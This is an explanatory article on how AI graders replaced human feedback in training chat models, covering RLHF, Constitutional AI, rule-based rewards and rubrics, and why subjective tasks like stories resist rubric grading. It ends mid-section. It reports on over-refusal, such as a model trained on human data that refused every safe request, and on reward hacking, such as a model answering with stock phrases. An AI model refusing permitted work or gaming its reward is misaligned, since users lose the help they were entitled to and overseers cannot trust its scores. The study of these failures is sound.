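# The limits of AI graders on subjective tasks, and the shift of safety judgement from people to AI

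## How AI graders came to replace some human feedback

An AI grader is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of another language model. Developers use AI graders to measure how well a chat model answers, and they also train the model on the scores, which used to require large numbers of paid human judges. In July 2024 OpenAI described one such method, rule-based rewards, in which a grader checks each answer against short written rules about safe behaviour. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI's announcement of the method, warned that such rules are hard to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a high-quality essay. It also warned that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight of AI safety, and might amplify bias if the grader is biased.

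Anyone deciding whether an AI grader can stand in for people has to ask how well it can judge work whose quality depends on the reader, and how much of the judgement about what is safe people should hand over to it. The answers depend on how developers train chat models and where in that process they used to rely on human judgement.

### How a chat model learns from human judgement

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage but is poor at conversation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and a treaty on plant breeding. Post-training is everything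 developers do afterwards to turn such a model into a usable assistant.

The classic recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, or examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict their preferences. Finally, the model being trained, called the policy model, answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty kept the policy model from drifting too far from the model trained on the demonstrations.

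One of the sample prompts from that work asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. Suppose the model writes two such stories and a contractor prefers story B to story A. The reward model gives each story a score, and the predicted chance that a person prefers B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is B's score minus A's. If both stories start at 0.5, the prediction is 50%. Training on the contractor's choice raises B's score and lowers A's, and at scores of 1 and 0 the prediction reaches 73%. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score a story that nobody has read, and that score is used as the reward.

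The reward model receives only the contractor's choice, not the reasons for it. The contractor may have picked story B because the seal was funnier, or just because B was longer. Ouyang and colleagues also found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward reflects what a group of people tends to prefer and can't settle which story is better.

The reward that drives training is therefore a proxy for the quality developers want. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward while that quality stays the same or falls.

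### Human preferences and human-checked rules

The early experiments in replacing some human feedback with AI used models that are now several generations old. The starting point was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on goals that a person can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula, such as a good backflip. Contractors watched pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A reward model learned from their choices, on the same principle as chess Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

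The learned reward was designed to save human time. A reinforcement learning agent may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to score in full. With a learned reward, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough for the backflip. So a model was already doing most of the scoring in 2017, and again when Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, though every score still traced back to choices that people had made.

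DeepMind then asked people to judge whether a chat model had broken specific rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a model trained on 23 plain-language rules, including "Do not offer financial advice". A rater received one rule, tried to steer the conversation so that Sparrow would break it, and then reported whether it had. A rule reward model learned to estimate the probability of a violation, and Sparrow's training combined this estimate with an ordinary preference score. Sparrow broke the rules in 8% of conversations when raters tried to make it do so.

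The separate rules made the judgements more precise, but people still had to make all of them. OpenAI later counted more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations in the project. DeepMind collected less data for several rules, including those on stereotypes and insults, out of concern for the raters' well-being. Sparrow did not become more resistant to attempts to make it break those rules, and Glaese and colleagues suspected that the smaller amount of data was one of the causes.

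### Constitutional AI

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, replaced all human labels for harmlessness with labels from AI. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 short principles about harm, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply them. They had evidence that a model could do this from a test of 438 pairs of answers, in which one answer was more helpful, honest or harmless than the other. When their larger models reasoned step by step before choosing, they were almost as accurate as a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human preferences.

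The method has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. The supervised stage starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. Anthropic gives it a prompt likely to draw out a harmful answer. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model names an app that does it. Anthropic then asks the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and the model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Asked to rewrite the answer, the model advises against the hacking and mentions legal trouble. Anthropic ran four rounds of criticism and revision for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model wrote the rest. Anthropic then trained a fresh pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it would stay useful.

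The reinforcement learning stage is the same as RLHF except for the source of the labels. The newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model receives both as a multiple-choice question with one principle attached, such as which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigns to the two options, such as 0.8 and 0.2, become the label. These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the labelling model reasoned before choosing, it assigned nearly all the probability to one option, and a policy model trained on those labels gave more extreme answers, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

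Anthropic trained one reward model on the 182,831 comparisons in which the AI judged harmlessness and 135,296 in which people still judged helpfulness.

Crowdworkers who compared the finished models rated the constitutional ones as more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels. Some of that advantage may come from better instructions rather than a better judge. These crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question, while the workers who produced the older labels had no such instruction and probably rewarded dodging. In a clear case of reward hacking, a model trained for too long answered most hostile prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

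### AI labels, rules and rubrics

AI feedback means preference labels or scores produced by a model instead of a person, and training on it is called RLAIF. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared it with human feedback, using the same training procedure but changing the source of the labels. They showed the AI labeller every pair of answers in both orders, because it tended to favour answers based on their position. Human evaluators then compared the resulting models with a baseline that had not gone through reinforcement learning. For summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred the AI-labelled model to the baseline 71% of the time and the human-labelled model 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. On harmless dialogue, 88% of the AI-labelled model's answers were harmless, compared with 76% of the human-labelled model's.

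Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model and having a language model score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. Evaluators preferred the results to the baseline at least as often as they had with the reward model. All of this evidence comes from short summaries and assistant replies, which are very different from essays. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the substitution as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. The important questions are then how closely the two match and how the mismatch affects the model trained on the AI's preferences.

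OpenAI had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, and described them the next year in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The paper objected that a principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the AI to decide what harm is. The researchers therefore split a detailed policy into yes-or-no statements for a grader to check and added the result to the reward.

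From 2025, developers extended the idea beyond safety with rubrics, which are lists of criteria, often weighted, that a grader checks one by one. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had a strong model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. Essential items counted 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, so if a rubric had one item of each kind, an answer that missed only the optional one would earn 1.7 divided by 2.0, or 0.85. In the version that worked best, the grader instead read the whole rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10. Models trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on overall scores given without a rubric. The test was HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria that physicians wrote.

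With rubrics, AI took over writing the criteria as well as marking against them. On a held-out part of HealthBench, models trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Models trained on AI-written rubrics scored 35.9% if the AI had seen a reference answer when it wrote them, and 32.0% if it had not. AI also replaced people in the final evaluation. Anthropic and Google had asked people to compare the finished models, but in Scale AI's main HealthBench comparison a small model, GPT-4o-mini, both supplied the training reward and marked the test. The rubric-trained models also gained 7% on a multiple-choice science exam, which is better evidence because marking it takes little judgement.

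### Why laboratories made the change

The most obvious reason is cost. RLHF takes tens of thousands of human labels, and Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling was more than ten times cheaper. AI feedback is also faster to update, because a laboratory that changes its objective can rewrite a principle in an afternoon instead of commissioning new human labels. Safety policies change often as models become more capable and people find new uses for them, which leaves old labels out of date. Mu and colleagues add that human labels can be wrong in ways nobody intended. In one of their experiments, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to someone in another country. Bai and colleagues also wanted transparency, since a reader can understand a page of principles but no one can read and summarise tens of thousands of labels.

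By 2026 AI grading had become an ordinary part of post-training. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), preference comparisons and rubrics are the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers a program can't check. Even in mathematics and coding, where a program often can, developers add rubrics to reward sound reasoning as well as a correct result, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the use of rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) note that cheap, weak graders remain a common choice for this work, partly because strong ones cost much more to run. These accounts agree with one another, but they are researchers' descriptions of their field rather than a count of training runs.

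AI graders do three jobs, and a mistake does more damage in some than in others. In evaluation, the grader measures a finished model, so a wrong score misleads whoever reads the results but doesn't change the model. In training, the score is the reward, so the model gives more of any kind of answer that the grader overrates. In safety judgement, the grader decides whether an answer breaks a policy on, say, hate speech or self-harm, and whether a refusal was called for. Human annotators used to make these decisions case by case. Rule-based rewards make the grader's safety judgement part of the training reward, so when the grader misjudges an answer, the model learns the wrong behaviour.

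## Turning a safety policy into rules an AI can grade

Rule-based rewards start from two documents that people write. The content policy lists the kinds of request that count as unsafe, and the behaviour policy gives the right way to respond to each kind. Mu and colleagues tested the method with a simplified content policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. They treat writing such policies as outside the scope of their work, so the method begins only after people have decided what a model should refuse. If the policy is bad, a grader that applies it accurately will train a badly behaved model.

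### From policy to propositions

The behaviour policy allows three types of response. A hard refusal contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. The model should use it for requests for malware or for help with a violent crime. A soft refusal is for users who may harm themselves. The model should acknowledge how the user feels and gently encourage them to seek help, while declining to describe methods. For everything else, the model should comply by giving a full answer.

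The researchers deliberately included many requests that look dangerous but deserve an answer. A user might ask the model to classify a hateful sentence, summarise a news report about a crime, or write a story whose main character dies by suicide. A model that never trains on such requests can learn to over-refuse, rejecting anything that mentions a dangerous subject.

Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate on narrow questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, than on rating an answer against a long policy. That was a reason for OpenAI not to give a grader both policies and ask for one overall mark. Teachers face a similar choice. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) explains that educational researchers distinguish analytic rubrics, which score criteria one at a time, from holistic rubrics, which are faster to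 apply but less informative.

Mu and colleagues broke the two policies into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer. For example, one states that the answer contains a short apology, and another that it criticises the user's request or morals. Others cover threats, insults, disclaimers, references to a safety policy, and any content the policy forbids.

The same proposition can count for or against an answer, depending on the response type. A soft refusal has to encourage the user to seek professional help, but that encouragement is a flaw in a hard refusal, which should be short. The rules then sort each answer into one of five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws of style, unacceptable, illogical, or containing forbidden content. A short apology and "I can't help with that" is an ideal answer to a malware request. Adding "That request is reprehensible" makes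 it unacceptable.

### How the grader's answers become a reward

The grader receives a conversation, one proposition, a description of the policy and a few examples, and answers yes or no. OpenAI uses the probability the grader assigns to each answer instead of the answer itself, so a proposition with a 0.9 probability of "yes" enters the calculation as 0.9. These numbers are called features. The five classes supply five more, which OpenAI calculates by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescaling the results. The total is 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for complying answers.

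To test the grader's instructions against human judgement, the researchers built a gold set, a small collection of answers labelled by people. A model wrote the conversations, and the researchers marked every proposition true or false for 518 answers: 268 for requests the model should comply with, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft refusals. They then reworded the instructions by hand, checked the grader's mistakes and reworded the instructions again. The gold set is the only new human-labelled data the method needs for training.

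The total reward is a sum:

total reward = reward model score + (w₁ × φ₁) + (w₂ × φ₂) + … + (w_N × φ_N)

Each φ is a feature and each w is its weight, which can be positive or negative. The reward model score comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on human comparisons of helpfulness, none of which involved unsafe requests. This helpful-only model was not trained to score a refusal above well-written instructions for a crime, so the weighted features have to correct for this.

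OpenAI sets the weights with artificial examples. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, a model writes one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen flaws, and one answer that contains the forbidden content. The researchers know the correct order without asking anyone, because they specified what each answer should be like. They did this for about 6,700 prompts and looked for weights that make the total reward put the four answers in the right order. For every pair in which answer A should beat answer B, the hinge loss measures how far the weights fall short:

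loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of B − total reward of A)

The loss is zero if A scores at least 1 higher than B, and otherwise it grows with the shortfall. Fitting adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

Suppose a user asks for malicious code, and the helpful-only reward model gives a working program 2.0 and an ideal refusal 1.0. Without rules, the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 1.0 = 2. If the weighted features add −1.5 to the program's score and +1.5 to the refusal's, the totals become 0.5 and 2.5. The refusal now has the higher reward, and the loss is 0, because 1 + 0.5 − 2.5 = −1 and the loss cannot go below 0.

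The correction is weaker when the grader assigns less certain probabilities. Suppose the weight is −1.5 for forbidden content and +1.5 for a statement of inability to comply, and the grader assigns a 50% probability that the program is forbidden and 80% that the refusal states an inability to comply. The rule rewards shrink to −0.75 and +1.2, and the totals are 1.25 for the program and 2.2 for the refusal. The refusal still scores higher, but the gap of 0.95 is less than 1, so the loss is 0.05.

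Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each response type were enough. The weights stay fixed while the policy model trains. Each time the model answers a prompt, the grader supplies the features and the formula gives the reward.

### How accurate the grader is

Small models are not accurate enough for this job. Mu and colleagues tested four sizes of grader on the gold set. The smallest averaged 43.8% accuracy across propositions, worse than the roughly 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. The middle two averaged 68.1% and 74.8%, and the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4, averaged 93.6%. Models trained with the smaller graders refused more safe requests. The 93.6% may be a little high, since the researchers had tuned the grader's instructions on the same set.

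The average also hides differences between propositions. The largest grader was right 99.6% of the time about threatening language and 98.3% of the time about statements of inability to comply. Its worst result, 82.9%, was on whether an answer is complete and accurate, the proposition closest to a judgement of overall quality.

The rules also depend on an earlier decision about which type of response each prompt calls for. In the rule-based runs, an automated classifier made that decision. Human annotators agreed with 85% of its "comply" labels, 90% of its hard refusals and 96% of its soft refusals. If the annotators were right, roughly 430 of the 2,855 training prompts labelled "comply" had the wrong label, and training rewarded the policy model for answering some requests that it should have refused.

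Interpreting a request may be harder than checking the form of an answer. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, had the open model Llama 3.3 70B answer a fixed set of questions about 200 prompts, and compared its answers with the most common answer among six human raters. When the question was whether a prompt was framed as fiction, the model matched the raters every time, though there were only 12 such prompts. Its accuracy was 94% on whether the user wanted a specific method, but only 76% on whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions. In all 43 errors on that last question, the model found a request for instructions where the raters did not. Under Lyu and Rahmani's rules, a refusal is the right response to a sensitive request for instructions, so these errors can make an over-refusal count as justified.

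For eight prompts, the model replied with a refusal or a message of support instead of filling in the form. All eight were among the 22 prompts that the dataset marked as harmful and about self-harm. A grader with safety training can therefore fail on the prompts where a safety grade matters most. For OpenAI's grader, Mu and colleagues chose a helpful-only model, which lacks that training, because it labelled forbidden content more precisely.

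*SAVeR²* (2026), a method for the safety training of reasoning models, gave a grader written guidelines for scoring both the reasoning and the final answer, which brought its scores closer to those of human annotators.

Lyu and Rahmani turn the answers into a preference by applying eight hand-written rules and a fixed ranking of verdicts instead of fitting weights. They store every intermediate answer, so anyone can recompute a label and see which answer produced it. They caution that this only makes the label reproducible, since a wrong answer about the prompt gives the same wrong label every time.

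### What the experiments found

Mu and colleagues compared three large models. The helpful-only model had no safety data. The human-data model also learned from people who scored four answers to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. These people had already labelled similar prompts for months. The third model trained on the same safety prompts with rule-based rewards.

For the human evaluation, researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. They decided that 283 of the prompts called for compliance, 70 for a hard refusal and none for a soft refusal, so this evaluation gives no evidence about how the models talk to people at risk of self-harm. The table also includes an automated test on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

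| Model | Answers without unsafe content (human evaluation) | Safe requests not refused (human evaluation) | F1 | Answers without unsafe content (WildChat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 | 69.34% |
| Human safety data | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 | 99.82% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 | 96.03% |

OpenAI's headline result is an F1 score of 97.1, against 91.7 for the human-data model. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages reported before it, or twice their product divided by their sum. For the human-data model that is 2 × 100 × 84.70 / 184.70 = 91.7. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower percentage, so a model that refuses everything can't score well.

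But F1 gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, which hides the human-data model's lower rate of unsafe answers. In the human evaluation, that model gave no unsafe answers, while 2.73% of the rule-trained model's answers were unsafe. On the WildChat prompts, the rule-trained model also gave more unsafe answers, about 4% compared with about 0.2% for the human-data model. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, put the rates at 4.8% and 1.2%. The rule-trained model was more useful, refusing only 3% of the safe requests in the human evaluation, while the human-data model refused 15%. For example, the human-data model apologised and declined when a user asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

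F1 is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. The helpful-only model, trained with no safety data, scored 95.8, well ahead of the human-data model. Most prompts in the human evaluation were safe, and few answers to safe prompts contain anything forbidden, so a high percentage of safe answers is easy to reach. On WildChat, where every prompt had been flagged as unsafe, nearly a third of the same model's answers were unsafe. Whether an F1 of 97.1 is better than 91.7 in practice depends on how many refusals of harmless questions a developer would accept to prevent one harmful answer, which can't be determined from F1.

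OpenAI also ran an automated evaluation on a separate internal set of 1,338 prompts, which did include soft refusals. The rule-trained model scored 93.95% on avoiding unsafe content and 94.95% on answering safe requests, compared with 99.04% and 84.40% for the human-data model. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the human evaluation, because the prompts differ. They are also weaker evidence, because the automated evaluation used the same propositions as the training reward, and Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the two could share errors. The headings on an appendix's results for medium-sized models appear to be swapped, which makes the human-data model look less safe than the rule-trained one.

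Two other results favour the rules. The researchers trained a model on only 518 answers from the human safety data, the same number as in the gold set. It did slightly worse than the rule-trained model on both safety and over-refusal, though different annotators had labelled the two sets of answers. The rule-trained model also scored about as well as the other two models on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

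### How the human data failed

The human-data model in these comparisons was a second attempt. The first one refused every safe request in the evaluation and scored perfectly on safety.

The cause was an imbalance in the comparisons. The researchers had asked annotators to collect varied answers to each prompt but hadn't specified how often to include a bad refusal. Only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal that an annotator ranked low. Across the whole dataset, good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one, so the reward model learned to score a refusal of a safe request almost as highly as a helpful answer. The safety data was only about 1% of the reward model's training data, but it was enough to ruin the policy model. The researchers noticed only after reinforcement learning had finished. They replaced one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of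 about 50, and trained again.

Rule-based rewards avoid this failure because no reward model has to infer the rules from examples. If the policy model refuses a safe request during training, the grader flags the refusal and the reward drops immediately.

The annotators who favoured a US suicide hotline number for all users made a different mistake. The instructions left the point open, so the annotators used their own judgement. OpenAI's soft-refusal rules treat lists of resources as a fault, and the grader can apply that consistently to every answer. But the rule also discourages giving a number that is right for the user's country.

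In both failures the researchers had forgotten to write something down. With rule-based rewards, a rule-writer can overlook a case just as easily, and the grader will then miss it in every answer. But the mistake is easier to fix because there are no old labels to replace.

### From refusing to partial answers

Other developers have taken up the approach. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a similar reward, with up to 1.5 points for a safe answer and 1 point for answering a sensitive request instead of refusing it. A separate check reduces the whole reward to zero if the model claims to have looked up a safety rule when it has not.

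OpenAI, though, has since replaced the strict choice between refusing and complying that its rules were built to enforce. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the training of GPT-5 and argue that this choice fails when the user's intent is unclear. In their example, two prompts ask for the same details about igniting a compound used in fireworks. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered the one worded like an engineering problem and refused the other, which was slightly blunter.

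GPT-5 learned three ways to respond: a direct answer, a refusal that suggests alternatives, and a "safe-completion", which gives general guidance without operational detail. To compute the reward, one model scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, another scores safety from 0 to 1, and OpenAI multiplies the two scores.

When scores are added, a high helpfulness score can outweigh a safety penalty. In the malware example, a program that scored 5.0 for helpfulness would still total 3.5 after the rule penalty of −1.5, beating the refusal's 2.5. Fitting the weights makes such cases rare on the artificial examples but can't rule them out elsewhere. If the scores are multiplied instead, an answer that scores zero for safety gets a total of zero, however helpful it is.

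Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two models that differed only in their safety training. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse or comply. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

Under the new approach, the grader has to estimate whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. This is a matter of degree, and it is much harder to judge than a proposition about a short apology. Rules describe the form of a refusal well, but they are less suited to deciding how much a model can safely tell a chemistry student.

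### Can a task be written as rules?

Four questions help to decide whether a task suits this kind of grading: whether a judge can assess each criterion separately, whether meeting all the criteria makes a response good, whether people can list the failures in advance, and whether informed people agree. The answers for a refusal are almost the opposite of those for a short story.

A grader can check separately whether a refusal contains an apology and whether it insults the user, because neither depends on the other. The most careful attempt at a similar list of separate criteria for stories is in *Art or Artifice?* (2023). The researchers asked eight people with professional or academic backgrounds in creative writing how they would measure creativity, then sorted the 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels "natural and earned".

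In the story of the bear's trip to the beach, a grader can easily check whether the bear befriends a seal and goes home. Whether the return feels earned depends on how the friendship developed, what the bear left behind, and how fast the story moved, so judging the ending requires judging nearly everything else. The researchers tried to write tests that did not depend on one another, but experts who applied them to stories agreed only moderately on individual tests.

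The policy defines an ideal hard refusal as one that has every required element and no undesired one. Meeting all of these criteria is therefore enough to make an answer a good refusal.

The evidence about stories is mixed. In *Art or Artifice?*, a story's final score is the number of tests it passes. Experts agreed strongly on this total but only moderately on its parts, which the researchers took as confirmation that the tests are additive. Developers have also trained models on such totals. *Writer-R1* (2026), a system for open-ended writing, uses the share of a rubric's points that a grader awards as the training reward.

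However, graders can agree strongly on a total score that measures the wrong thing. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three undergraduates in Korean language and literature scored 30 Korean argumentative essays, six by students and 24 by language models, against 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.82 for the total, but only 0.41 for the creativity of the content and 0.23 for natural phrasing.

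The models' essays scored 18 points higher on average than the students' essays. Spelling and a suitably formal register accounted for 45% of that gap, and every reader gave every model essay full marks for spelling. The students scored higher on creativity of content. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that the models wrote better, though much of the total was for correctness. The sample is small and the models are now old. Argumentative essays are also more regular than stories, which should, if anything, make them easier to score by rubric.

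Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out another weakness of adding up points in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, which is that different patterns of success can earn the same reward. A story that passes on pacing and setting scores 2, and so does one that passes on originality and its ending, though few readers would call them equally good. They replace the sum with a statistical model from educational testing that treats the whole pattern of passes as evidence about one underlying quality. This assumes that every criterion is a sign of that quality, which is reasonable for a refusal but less so for a story. Improving a story's originality can make its pacing worse, and an experimental story may be good because it abandons the balance that other criteria reward.

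Listing the possible failures in advance is also much easier for a refusal than for a story. A refusal can be rude, confused, evasive, too long, or not a refusal at all. OpenAI's propositions cover most of these in a page, and researchers can add a line if they discover a new fault. Writers don't all list the same tests for a story. Of the eight writers in *Art or Artifice?*, six proposed a test of character development and only one proposed a test of the ending. They had 20 minutes for the first round of suggestions, so the others may well care about endings, but a developer who had consulted only those seven would have had a rubric with no test of the ending.

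Some faults in a story also depend on what others have written. A cliché is a phrase or plot that too many people have already used, so a list of clichés goes out of date as writers and models overuse new phrases and plots. Current rubrics are poor at describing faults anyway. Mahmoud and colleagues found that most of the weight in these rubrics goes to things an answer should include.

Informed people can agree about refusals because they have a written policy to consult. When an annotator and the classifier disagreed about which response a prompt called for, a researcher could check the policy to settle the matter, or fix the policy if it was vague. People do disagree about what the policy should be, as with OpenAI's own move to partial answers, but that argument takes place before grading starts.

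Two experienced readers who disagree about the bear's return home have no such document. Both may have read the story well but want different things from it. *LLM-Rubric*, a 2024 system that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* treats as the foundation of this line of work, predicts each rater's judgement separately instead of averaging out disagreement as noise. A developer who uses a single story rubric for everyone favours some of those readers' preferences over others'.

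## Choosing whose taste the grader should match

A developer who wants an AI grader for stories first has to find out why readers disagree. People call a judgement subjective when the right answer depends on the reader, when readers share a standard they can't easily put into words, or when there is no right answer at all. Each case needs a different kind of grading.

### What "subjective" can mean

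A parent reading the bear story to a four-year-old may want a calm ending, while a magazine editor may want an unsettling one, and each would judge it the same way next week. When readers differ like this, a grader can be accurate only if its instructions or training data specify whose taste it should match.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for such differences in five datasets of 1,471 stories and film synopses judged by 101 people. They measured 17 properties of each text, such as sentence length and variation in emotion, and trained a separate model for each reader to predict that reader's choices. They then grouped the readers by the properties that mattered most in those models. For a group of mainly lay readers, these were sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, while for a group of mainly critics and professional writers, they were range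 of themes, sentence rhythm and shifts in emotion.

In one dataset, lay readers preferred AI text 57.59% of the time, and the experts in *Art or Artifice?* preferred it 2.16% of the time. These figures probably exaggerate the difference in taste, because the lay readers compared a small model's synopses with those of average writers, while the experts compared chatbots' stories with stories from *The New Yorker*.

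Readers can also agree about a story without being able to explain why. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of people's shared preference can be written down as criteria. The researchers collected 2.8 million texts, from jokes to patents, with records of which ones people had voted for, accepted or given prizes. For each task they trained one model on scores for written criteria, which a program or an AI grader could check, and another on those scores plus the full text. The difference between the two models' results estimates how much the criteria miss.

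One task used stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories to a prompt and vote on them. The criteria model ranked a popular story above an unpopular one 66.5% of the time, and the full model did so 79.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the criteria captured 16.5 of the full model's 29.2 points above guessing, or 57%. Going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the result only from 60.7% to 66.5%. Part of the gap between the two models may have nothing to do with story quality. When the researchers controlled for misleading signals, the full model's result fell towards 73%, which would mean the criteria captured up to 72% of its points above guessing.

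Even a carefully written rubric will leave out part of a shared standard of this kind, so the grader also needs examples of readers' actual choices. Spangher and colleagues suggest keeping people involved in the tasks where written criteria miss the most.

In other cases, readers have no stable preference for a grader to match. If two versions of the bear story differ only in whether the seal is called Otto or Sam, a reader who has to choose may choose differently next week. A grader will still score both, and training on those scores would teach the policy model a preference that no reader holds. Developers should treat such pairs as ties or leave them out.

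Asking the same readers twice helps distinguish these cases. If their choices are stable but differ between groups, the groups have different tastes. If readers agree but written criteria can't predict their choices, they share a standard nobody has managed to write down. Readers who contradict themselves may have no preference, or the question may have been unclear. In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), 68 readers scored creativity without a definition. Afterwards, 21 said they had judged style and fluency, another 21 said how original or predictable the plot was, and 22 didn't answer. Averaging their scores therefore mixes judgements of style with judgements of plot.

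### How much readers agree

Inter-rater agreement is how often people give the same judgement. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who guess will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers compare the same 100 pairs of stories and choose the same story in 70 of them. If each picks the first story about half the time, they would agree on about 50 by luck. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than luck and 1 means perfect agreement.

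If a grader matches the first reader on 68 of the pairs, it is almost as close to the first reader as the second reader, who matched on 70, so its accuracy is better than it looks. No grader could agree with both readers on every pair, because it has to contradict one of them on the 30 pairs where they disagree. Its average agreement with the two therefore can't exceed 85%.

The realistic limit is a little lower. If each reader follows a shared taste 82% of the time and departs from it independently the rest of the time, two readers would agree on about 70% of pairs (0.82² + 0.18²), as in the example. A grader that followed the shared taste perfectly would still match each reader only 82% of the time, so a developer who demanded 95% could not get it.

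Kappa is harder to interpret when one label is rare. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers judge phrases in short passages of fiction, and the writers labelled only about 7% of them as novel. Two people who each labelled 7% of phrases at random would agree on 87% of them, almost entirely on phrases that neither had labelled. Ordinary kappa subtracts that 87%, so it can look low even when people agree on nearly everything. The researchers therefore used a version that sets chance agreement at 50%, and reported 0.78. But random labelling would score 0.74 on that version, so 0.78 is only weak evidence that the writers found the same phrases novel.

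Researchers have also built tests for deciding when a model can replace a human judge. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed one that needs only a modest set of human-labelled examples, but it was designed for cases where the same people label every example. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that condition. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each example, swaps one of them for the model's label, and compares agreement within the two panels. The model passes if the mixed panel agrees about as well as the human one, and about 100 examples are often enough. But the result depends on who is on the panel, and a poor grader can pass if the people on it barely agree with one another.

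### Trained writers and lay readers

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) had experts and lay judges read the same pairs of excerpts, so differences between the two groups' judgements can't come from their having read different texts.

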